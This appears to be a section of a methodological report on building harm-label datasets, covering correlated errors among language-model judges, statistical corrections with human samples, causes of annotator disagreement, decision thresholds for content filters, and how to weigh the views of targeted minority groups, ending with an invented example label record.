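Language models' errors can be so correlated that adding more models barely improves accuracy. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the nine models equivalent to 2.2 independent annotators. The majority vote was right on 72.0% of items, and the best single model on 71.8%. With independent errors, the vote would have been right about 94% of the time. Dawid–Skene, which also assumes that errors are independent given the true label, did slightly worse than the vote, at 70.7%.

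Human errors are correlated too, since some items mislead or divide almost everyone. Kohli estimates that ten people count as four to six independent annotators on such tasks, which is still about twice the equivalent number for the nine models.

*How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) directly measured how well language models substitute for human raters of toxicity. The study gave 32 models 1,000 English news comments, each of which at least 50 people had rated. When the models voted on whether a comment was toxic, their 32 votes counted as 1.7 votes. Their average estimated the share of people who would call a comment toxic about as accurately as the average of 1.5 randomly chosen raters. The average of three people from the same population would have had about half the squared error. The sample deliberately included many comments that divide people, so the models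 might look better on a more typical collection.

Choosing a more varied panel of models helps only a little. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten models that compared pairs of answers provided as much evidence as 3.5 independent ones, and varying the model family, prompt style or training seed did not remove their shared errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors are more correlated among models from the same developer and among more accurate models, so a team that picks the best models may get less variety than it expects.

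Models also seem to share errors on questions that require local knowledge. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that answered a question wrongly chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models was right on 84% of questions, compared with 91% for the best single model. In *Evaluating LLMs as Judges of Counterspeech Quality Against Online Hate Speech* (2026), models agreed with each other about how suitable replies to hateful posts were, but hardly agreed with human experts.

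### How models outvote the people

Shared errors break local independence, so a consensus model gives the annotators who share them too much weight.

Suppose three people share a norm and each has a competence of 0.6. A team adds ten models that have in effect learned another key, perhaps the norms of English-language websites. The two keys agree on 75% of items, and each model has a competence of 0.9 in its own key. The corrected match is then 0.81 between two models, 0.36 between two people, and 0.27 between a model and a person. Fitting one key to all 13 gives these results:

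| | Each person | Each model |
|---|---|---|
| Real competence in the community's norm | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| Estimated competence | 0.32 | 0.90 |
| What "harmful" should do to the odds of harm | × 4 | × 2.6 |
| What it does in the fitted model | × 1.9 | × 19 |

The estimates reverse the ranking, and a single language model now outweighs all three people, whose combined answers change the odds by a factor of only about 7. If all three people call a post harmless and all ten models call it harmful, the consensus model gives a probability of nearly 100% that it is harmful, while the correct probability, starting from even odds, is about 4%. The usual checks would not reveal the problem, because every competence is positive and the first eigenvalue is about 11 times the second.

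The error comes from entering the models as ten separate annotators. If the team first combines their answers by majority vote and enters the result as one extra annotator, the fitted competences are correct: 0.6 for each person and about 0.5 for the panel. A "harmful" vote from the panel then triples the odds that an item is harmful, a slightly smaller increase than one person's vote gives. The method still depends on the people sharing a norm and working independently.

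### Choosing what people should label

Models can save annotators' time without supplying any final labels. A model as accurate as the annotator in the earlier tweet example would flag about 1,020 of 10,000 ordinary tweets, including 23 of the 29 hateful ones. Three people could read those, but not all 10,000. Missing the other six hateful tweets could be a serious loss, because they may be the ones that rely on local meanings. The team should therefore also give its annotators a random sample of the tweets the model didn't flag.

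Disagreement between models can show where people are needed. When Kohli's nine models were unanimous, they were right 90.9% of the time, compared with 63.1% when they split. The split items contained about 251 of the panel's 280 mistakes. But they also made up 68% of the collection, so sending them all to people would save only about a third of the work. About 29 mistakes would also go undetected, because the models agreed on those items.

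A model's stated confidence is a poorer guide. Reiter and colleagues found that it differed by 5 to 6 points from how often the model agreed with its own answers under another design, but by 16 to 22 points from how often the model agreed with an individual human annotator. Asking for confidence also changed the labels, raising the share of tweets called offensive by 2.3 points.

### A prior worth one or two people

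A team can also use the models' answers as a weak prior. The measurement by Li and colleagues suggests how weak it should be. Suppose 90% of a 32-model panel call a post harmful, but only one of three local annotators does. If the panel counts as 1.5 people, the estimated share of the community that would call the post harmful is

$$\frac{1.5\times0.9+1}{1.5+3}\approx0.52.$$

If the team counted the panel as 32 people, the estimate would be 0.85, and the three local answers would barely matter.

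The figure of 1.5 comes from English comments and is probably lower where models know the language or community less well. A team can check this by having the panel and its annotators label the same batch and comparing their labels. Even a weak prior can erase local differences, as answers borrowed from neighbouring communities can, so using one is safer for estimating how much harm a collection contains than for finding out what is distinctive about a community.

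### Correcting model labels with a human sample

When a team wants an overall figure, a small human sample can correct the models' bias. Statisticians call this prediction-powered inference. The team lets a model label everything, has people label a random sample, and adds the average difference between the two:

$$\text{corrected share} = \text{model's share} + \text{average of (human label} - \text{model label)}.$$

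Suppose the model flags 25% of 10,000 posts, and people label 400 of them. In that sample, the model flags 26 posts that people call harmless and misses six that they call harmful. The model therefore overstates the harmful share by $(26-6)/400=5$ percentage points, so the corrected share is 20%, with a standard error of 1.4 points. The 400 human labels alone would give a standard error of 2 points, and reducing it to 1.4 would take about 830 labels.

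The saving depends on how often the model disagrees with people. If it disagreed on 20% of posts instead of 8%, with the same bias of 5 points, the standard error would be about 2.2 points, which is higher than without the model. Kohli cites a related proof by Dorner and colleagues that, in evaluating AI systems, such corrections can at most halve the number of human labels needed when the judging model is no more capable than the model it judges.

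A sample of human labels can also show how reliable the model's labels are. Reiter and colleagues describe work by Merlo and colleagues, who estimated the error in models' judgments of search results after people had checked 6% to 16% of them. The sample is valid for only one model and one prompt, so a team that changes either needs to check again.

The correction improves the estimate of the overall share but doesn't show which posts have wrong labels. It also replaces the model's bias with whatever bias the annotators have in common. With three people, the corrected 20% is an estimate of the share those three would have flagged if they had read all 10,000 posts.

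## When should disagreement be kept instead of resolved?

Many teams settle a split vote without finding out what caused it. Majority voting is the usual method, but *Web(er) of Hate* also lists 27 hate-speech datasets for which teams brought in annotators from outside the original pool and eight for which they held a meeting. A meeting can correct a misread word, but an annotator who disagrees because their group has a different harm norm may only learn to keep quiet.

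### Five causes and a check for each

*Not All Subjectivity Is the Same!* (2026) separates disagreement caused by unclear instructions, unclear items and differences between annotators. Sandri and colleagues, as summarised in *Beyond Consensus* (2026), distinguish sloppiness, ambiguity, missing information and subjectivity, and found that subjectivity was the main cause of disagreement about offensive language. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026) adds identity, a mismatch between the annotators and the population the team wanted to hear from. It also warns that managers who can't name the cause may apply the wrong remedy.

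For local harm labels, five causes need different treatment:

| Cause | Check | Result that points to this cause | What to publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slip | The annotator labels the item again two weeks later | The answer changes | One label |
| Missing context | Add the thread, the video or facts about the author | The annotators converge | One label for the item with its context |
| Uncertainty about a shared norm | Ask for a range of answers and a reason | The ranges are wide and overlap | A label with its probability, or an interval |
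| Stable difference between groups | Two or three people from the dissenter's group label the disputed items | They side with the dissenter | One label per group |
| Personal difference | The same recruits label the same items | They side with the others, while the dissenter repeats the dissent | A soft label for personal reactions, or one label with its probability for a norm |

A team of five, such as three annotators, a coordinator and a researcher, has time for these checks if it mostly limits them to disputed items. If the annotators split on 300 of 1,000 posts, the one who disagreed with the other two on each post labels it again. These posts are mixed with 300 undisputed ones so that annotators can't guess which answers the team doubts. That takes 600 labels, a fifth of the original 3,000.

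Recruits need to label even fewer posts. Suppose D has repeatedly dissented on 20 posts about religion, and people give their own group's answer 90% of the time. A recruit from D's congregation will agree with D on about 18 of the 20 if they share D's norm, and on about two if they share the majority's. One recruit is enough to tell these cases apart, but that person may be unusual too, so two or three are safer.

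### Asking again

People often give different answers when asked twice whether the same text is offensive. In *Consistency is Key* (Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues, 2023), 16 American crowdworkers labeled 50 English texts as offensive or not, then repeated the task two weeks later. On average, workers gave the same answer as before 74.4% of the time, while two different workers agreed 68.3% of the time.

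If all the workers had the same settled view of each item but gave the opposite answer 15% of the time, each would repeat their own answer on $0.85^2 + 0.15^2 = 74.5\%$ of items, and any two would agree equally often. Slips and changes of mind could therefore account for most of the disagreement in this experiment. Self-agreement may be so much lower here than the 93% among Bazaid and Zubiaga's Arabic annotators because the team chose texts that had divided earlier annotators.

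A team can estimate how many of an annotator's dissents are settled. If $s$ is the slip rate and $r$ is the share of dissents that the annotator repeats, the settled share is

$$\frac{r-s}{1-2s}.$$

If D repeats 45 of 60 dissents and slips 15% of the time, the settled share is (0.75 − 0.15)/0.70 = 86%, or about 51 dissents. Each repeated dissent has a 97% chance of being settled. About half of the 15 that D did not repeat are also settled, and D slipped on the second answer. A changed answer therefore isn't enough reason to side with the majority, and the team should ask D about those 15 a third time.

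Abercrombie and colleagues hoped that asking people to label the same items again would also show why they disagreed. They expected real differences of view where people disagreed with each other but repeated their own answers, and ambiguous items or poor work where people also changed their own answers. To test this, two researchers marked the items as subjective, ambiguous or straightforward. Their marks had no significant relation to the agreement figures.

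That result is weak evidence against the idea, because the two researchers' own agreement on offensive language had a kappa of only 0.26. It does show that the cause of disagreement about a single post is hard to identify. An annotator's pattern over 60 posts is easier to interpret.

### Asking for reasons and adding context

Annotators' written reasons can show that they were judging different things. In the image study by Wang and colleagues, one annotator wrote, "Scary without knowing it is paint. Most would assume blood." Others objected to distorted faces or to images that didn't match their prompts. But annotators commented on only 16.8% of the images they rated, and a third of the annotators never commented. A team that needs reasons should therefore require them, but only for disputed posts, to keep the work manageable.

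Interviews with annotators can reveal faulty items. For *Hatemoji* (2021), three trained annotators labelled 3,930 test posts containing emoji, which the researchers had designed to be clearly hateful or clearly not. The annotators disagreed about 289 posts or flagged them as unrealistic. After interviewing each annotator separately, the researchers concluded that 119 of these were ambiguous or unrealistic and replaced them. A team working with real posts can't replace the unclear ones, but it can record what makes them unclear.

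The three English annotators of *ToxiREX* classified their own disagreements about 47 Reddit comments. When asked whom a comment's toxic implication was about, they had given the same answer for 68% of the comments. They found an error in 6% and decided that the different answers were all correct in 11%. They still disagreed on another 13% but accepted the other readings as valid, and the remaining 2% fitted none of these descriptions. The annotators made these judgments after seeing each other's answers, which may have made them more willing to accept those answers. All three had already agreed that the comments implied something toxic, so the figures don't show why people disagree about whether a post is harmful.

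Asking for ranges can separate doubt from disagreement before anyone talks. Chen and Zhang (2023), in *Judgment Sieve*, had annotators mark the lowest and highest toxicity rating they would accept for a comment. The average width of the ranges measures ambiguity. To measure disagreement, they used

$$M_d=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_i\sum_{j\neq i}\left(o_{ij}-w_j\right),$$

where $o_{ij}$ is the share of annotator $i$'s range that $j$'s range covers, and $w_j$ is the width of $j$'s range, which is roughly the overlap that chance would produce. A higher score means more disagreement. Here are two invented posts, rated from 0 to 1:

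| Post | A | B | C | Average width | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.2–0.8 | 0.3–0.9 | 0.1–0.7 | 0.6 | −0.36 |
| Second | 0.0–0.2 | 0.1–0.3 | 0.8–1.0 | 0.2 | 0.07 |

All three annotators are unsure about the first post, so context may help. All three are sure about the second, but C disagrees with the other two, so the team should look into C's reasons.

Chen and Zhang tested remedies for ambiguity and disagreement on 50 comments from Wikipedia discussion pages. Showing the preceding comment reduced ambiguity by 25.7% in the most ambiguous tenth. Having separate groups discuss disputed comments and write new guidelines reduced disagreement by 11.2% in the most disputed tenth. Each of those tenths contains only five comments, and items chosen for extreme scores tend to score less extremely the next time even without a remedy. Adding context to all the comments raised average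 disagreement by 3.5%, which is some reason to show context only for posts that annotators find unclear.

*Not All Subjectivity Is the Same!* points out that whether a post with a reclaimed slur is hateful depends on who wrote it. If the team can't find out whether the author belongs to the group the slur targets, it can publish two conditional labels, such as "harmless if the author belongs to the group, harmful otherwise".

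### What discussion changes

Discussion helps most when a question has a right answer that someone can demonstrate. *Cicero* (2018) found that back-and-forth discussion raised workers' accuracy on a difficult language task by 16.7 percentage points, compared with 6.8 points for a single exchange of arguments.

Schaekermann, Goh and colleagues (2018), in *Resolvable vs. Irresolvable Disagreement*, studied when discussion leads to agreement. Crowdworkers in groups of three, each with one dissenter, discussed whether a product review was sarcastic, or whether a sentence said that a person had lived or died in a place. They exchanged written arguments under pseudonyms in two rounds, then answered again individually. They could also answer "irresolvable". After some people dropped out, 206 groups of three and 102 pairs remained.

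Groups agreed less often when their members blamed their disagreement on personal taste, an unclear definition or contradictory evidence. The odds of agreeing were about a ninth as high in groups where everyone blamed taste as in groups where no one did. But the workers named these causes after the discussion, so some may have blamed taste because they had failed to agree.

Groups also agreed less often when their members wrote similar amounts. When everyone wrote the same amount, the odds of agreement were less than a quarter of those in a group where one member wrote almost nothing. In the less balanced groups, a well-informed member may have persuaded the rest, or the quiet members may have given in, so quick agreement is not evidence of a good discussion.

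Neither study used harm labels or examined what happens when the dissenter belongs to the group the content targets. An annotator who has to explain to two colleagues why a joke about her religion hurts risks more than someone arguing about whether a comment is sarcastic.

A team can check whether its dissenters are giving in to the majority by counting how often they prevail. If three annotators are each right 85% of the time and make independent errors, and half of the items are harmful, the majority is right in 85% of two-to-one splits. Discussions that always reached the right answer would end on the dissenter's side in about 15% of splits, or 30 out of 200. If dissenters prevail in only three out of 200, they are probably giving in. An annotator who is much less accurate than the other two would also lose more often, so the team should first check who the dissenters are.

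The procedure in *On the Role of Speech Data in Reducing Toxicity Detection Bias* (2024) gives dissenters some protection. Annotators first label every recording alone. Each then reviews the majority's answers privately and flags those they reject. In the meeting, the person who flagged an item speaks first, and the group can record "no consensus" if it can't agree. But dissenters have to flag their own dissents, and someone tired of being outvoted may stop doing so.

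Showing annotators a proposed answer can also influence them. For *Beyond the Keyword* (2026), two annotators labelled 1,000 Arabic posts by the kind of anxiety they expressed and disagreed on 489. One of the researchers then proposed a label for every post, and two people reviewed them all. The final label matched neither annotator in 80 of the 489 disputes. The review also changed 120 of the 511 labels on which the annotators agreed, so even unanimous labels can break a team's own rules. But *Beyond the Keyword* warns that the reviewers may have anchored on the proposed labels, so their agreement is not independent evidence.

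A team should save each annotator's first answers before any discussion and add later answers in new columns. It can speak to dissenters one at a time, as *Hatemoji* did, and let each annotator enter their final answer alone.

### Six kinds of output

After these checks, the team has to choose what to publish about an item.

| Output | Example | What it claims | Likely misreading |
|---|---|---|---|
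| One label | Harmful | The community's norm gives this answer, with little doubt | Everyone agreed |
| Label with its probability | Harmful, 0.85 | There is one norm, and the team is 85% sure of its answer | 85% of people find it harmful |
| Label per group | Older residents: harmful; younger: harmless | Each group has its own norm | Every member holds the group's view |
| Soft label | 60% harmful, 40% not | About 60% of people would call it harmful | The team is 60% sure |
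| Interval | Severity 40 to 70 out of 100 | The norm itself covers a range | The range is a margin of error |
| No label | Cannot say | The evidence doesn't support an answer | The item is harmless |

An interval suits a norm that is shared but vague. People in a town may agree that teasing a bride about her cooking is somewhere between mildly and moderately rude, but have no more exact standard. *The interval truth model* (Kloft) extends cultural consensus theory to such cases. Annotators answer with a range on a bounded scale, such as 0 to 100, and a hierarchical Bayesian model estimates the range they share.

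This consensus interval differs from a credible interval, which expresses the team's uncertainty and usually narrows as more people answer. If a thousand residents all say "40 to 70", the consensus interval is still 40 to 70, although the team is now very sure of it.

Averaging the lower ends and the upper ends separately is simpler, but it treats every range as equally informative. If A answers 20 to 40, B 30 to 50 and C 0 to 100, the average range is 17 to 63, even though C's range covers the whole scale and so gives no information about the post. In Kloft's simulations, the model did better than simple averages under the conditions studied. The real data came from verbal quantifiers, words such as "often" or "hardly ever", so how well the model works on harm is unknown.

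When a team leaves an item unlabeled, it should say why. The speech-data procedure distinguishes "no consensus", where the annotators can't agree on an answer, from "cannot say", where they agree that nobody could tell, for instance because the answer depends on who is speaking. More annotators might settle the first case, but the second needs more context. The team should keep both kinds of item in the dataset. If it deletes them, as the Tulu team did with its three-way splits, a classifier will do better on the test than on real posts.

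### From a probability to a decision

A content filter has to leave a post up or flag it, even if the dataset says only that the post is harmful with a probability of 0.25. The right choice depends on what each mistake costs. Let $p$ be the probability of harm, $c_{\text{false}}$ the cost of flagging a harmless post, and $c_{\text{missed}}$ the cost of leaving a harmful one. Flagging has an expected cost of $(1-p)\,c_{\text{false}}$ and leaving the post up has an expected cost of $p\,c_{\text{missed}}$. Flagging is therefore cheaper when

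$$p>\frac{c_{\text{false}}}{c_{\text{false}}+c_{\text{missed}}}.$$

If a missed harm is four times as bad as a false flag, the filter should flag any post whose probability of being harmful is above 1/(1 + 4) = 0.2. It should therefore flag a post with a 0.25 probability of being harmful, even though that post is probably harmless.

A system that bans users might weight the two errors the other way, because a wrongful ban is worse than a missed insult. Its threshold would then be 0.8, so it should take no action on the same post. A single label of "harmful" or "not harmful" would have been wrong for one of these systems. The team should publish the votes and the probability, and whoever runs the system should choose and publish the error weights.

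Human review is a third option besides leaving a post up or flagging it. Suppose a false flag has a loss of 1, a missed harm has a loss of 4, and a review has a loss of 0.3 and always finds the right answer. If $p$ is the probability that the post is harmful, leaving it up has the lowest expected loss when $4p<0.3$, or $p<0.075$, and flagging it does when $1-p<0.3$, or $p>0.7$. In between, the post should go to a reviewer. But if the community is divided, a reviewer only adds another opinion, and the money would be better spent on finding out which groups disagree.

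The threshold works only if the probabilities are roughly right. Consensus models tend to produce probabilities that are too extreme when annotators make the same errors, and a harmful post wrongly given a probability of 0.05 would not be reviewed. A team can check for this by having extra people label a sample of posts just below the threshold.

### When the majority accepts abuse

Disagreements are hardest when the majority is right about the local norm and the norm itself is the problem. Suppose a town has a small community of migrant families who work at its brick kilns. A resident comments on a video about the new school, "Kiln children should have their own tap." Most people in the town find this unremarkable, but the kiln families find it degrading.

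There is a good case for recording the town's answer as it is, because the label was meant to describe what people in the town consider harmful, and a team that changes unwelcome answers is no longer measuring that. Outsiders who override local norms may also replace them with their own, and many languages already have to rely on filters built around English. Fleisig and colleagues write that when a community sets its own rules, all of its members' views are important.

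But this argument supports publishing the majority's view, not acting on it. Even if most people in the town would call a comment harmless, it can still hurt the people it is about. By the same argument, the kiln families should have a say, since they live in the town too.

Some teams may want to give the targeted group's answers more weight, because its members bear the harm and may recognise insults that others miss. Fleisig and colleagues describe a range of practices from "democratic", where everyone's answer counts equally, to "expert-driven", where the best-informed people decide. They ask teams to choose a point on this range openly instead of defaulting to a majority vote.

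Equal weights can make it impossible for a small group to get a comment flagged on its own. Suppose the kiln families make up 10% of the town, all of them call the comment harmful and nobody else does. If a filter uses the share of people who object in place of $p$, it will flag the comment only if a missed harm is more than nine times as bad as a false flag. With the 4-to-1 ratio above, the comment stays up even though every kiln family objects.

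Giving extra weight to members of a targeted group has its own problems. Members don't all agree, and *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026) describes communities' attitudes towards reclaimed slurs as heterogeneous. If a team filters out anything that any member objects to, it may delete the group's own jokes. Expertise isn't a simple guide either. Waseem's 2016 study compared labels from its authors, amateurs, and activists with expertise in feminism and anti-racism. According to *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (2022), the study's authors often saw hate speech where the annotators did not, but *IYKYK* reports that amateurs labelled more text as hate speech than experts did. Asking a small group to judge every attack on it also exposes its members to a great deal of abuse. Fleisig and colleagues say this work may be an undue burden, especially if the group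 gets little in return.

A third approach sets a floor, meaning a minimum standard that no vote can lower. Human rights law is one possible source. For example, the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights requires states that have joined it to prohibit national, racial or religious hatred that incites discrimination, hostility or violence. A floor protects people who are too few to win a vote, even if the team couldn't recruit any of them as annotators.

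National law is a less reliable source. Some countries punish homosexuality or blasphemy, so a floor taken from their statutes could mark a gay man's post about his partner as harmful. International standards have gaps too. The covenant's rule on incitement does not mention sex or sexual orientation, and it covers only severe cases, so the remark about the tap might not qualify. A team also has to turn a legal principle into questions that annotators can answer. Fleisig and colleagues cite an experiment by Balagopalan and colleagues in which people were less likely to say that something broke a rule than that it had the features the rule forbids. The team should therefore test both kinds of question before using a floor.

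The three approaches conflict only if the dataset allows only one label per post. A team can record what most of the town would say and, separately, what members of the targeted group say about harm to themselves. The platform can then apply its floor and, for posts the floor doesn't cover, decide how heavily to weigh a missed harm after consulting the people who would suffer it. The filter will therefore sometimes enforce a stricter standard than the town's. The operator should disclose this and not describe its policy as the local norm.

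### A filled-in label record

A user can choose among these approaches only if the dataset includes enough information. More than half of the datasets in *Web(er) of Hate*, 78 in all, report no annotator demographics. Fleisig and colleagues recommend documenting how a team chose and filtered its annotators, how many items each labelled, what limits it set on acceptable answers and why it discarded any data.

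The record below, for the invented comment about the tap, includes a review date because norms change. Abercrombie and colleagues mention #MeToo and Black Lives Matter as events that may have shifted a whole population's judgments. A, B and C are the regular annotators. C comes from a kiln family, and the team recruited D and E from other kiln families after C repeatedly dissented.

| Field | Entry |
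|---|---|
| Item and context | "Kiln children should have their own tap", a comment on a video about the new school. Annotators saw the video's title and the two preceding comments. |
| Questions asked | 1. Would most adults in this town call this comment harmful? 2. Does this comment harm you or your family? (kiln families only) |
| Who answered | Question 1: A, B, C, D and E, all current residents. Question 2: C, D and E. The coordinator recruited them through a school and a workers' association, so they are not a random sample. |
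| Raw votes, before discussion | Question 1: A no, B no, C yes, D yes, E no. Question 2: C yes, D yes, E yes. |
| Checks | All five gave the same answers two weeks later. C's reason on question 1: "People laugh, but they know it is an insult." |
| Model and prior | Question 1: consensus model, competence 0.7 for each annotator, 20% of items harmful. Probability that the town's norm says "harmful": 0.04, or 0.02 to 0.15 if the base rate is between 10% and 50%. Question 2: no consensus model, because the answers are personal. |
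| Test of consensus | Question 1: 150 shared items about kiln families. First eigenvalue 4.1 times the second, no negative competences. A second norm that mostly agrees with the first could still pass. |
| Output | Town's norm: not harmful, with a 0.04 probability of harm. Kiln families: harmful to all three who answered, too few to estimate a share for all families. No combined label. |
| Decision, stored separately | The platform's floor forbids calls to segregate public services, so the filter flags the comment. The town's label stays unchanged. |
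| Date for review | November 2027, or earlier if the team recruits more people from kiln families. |
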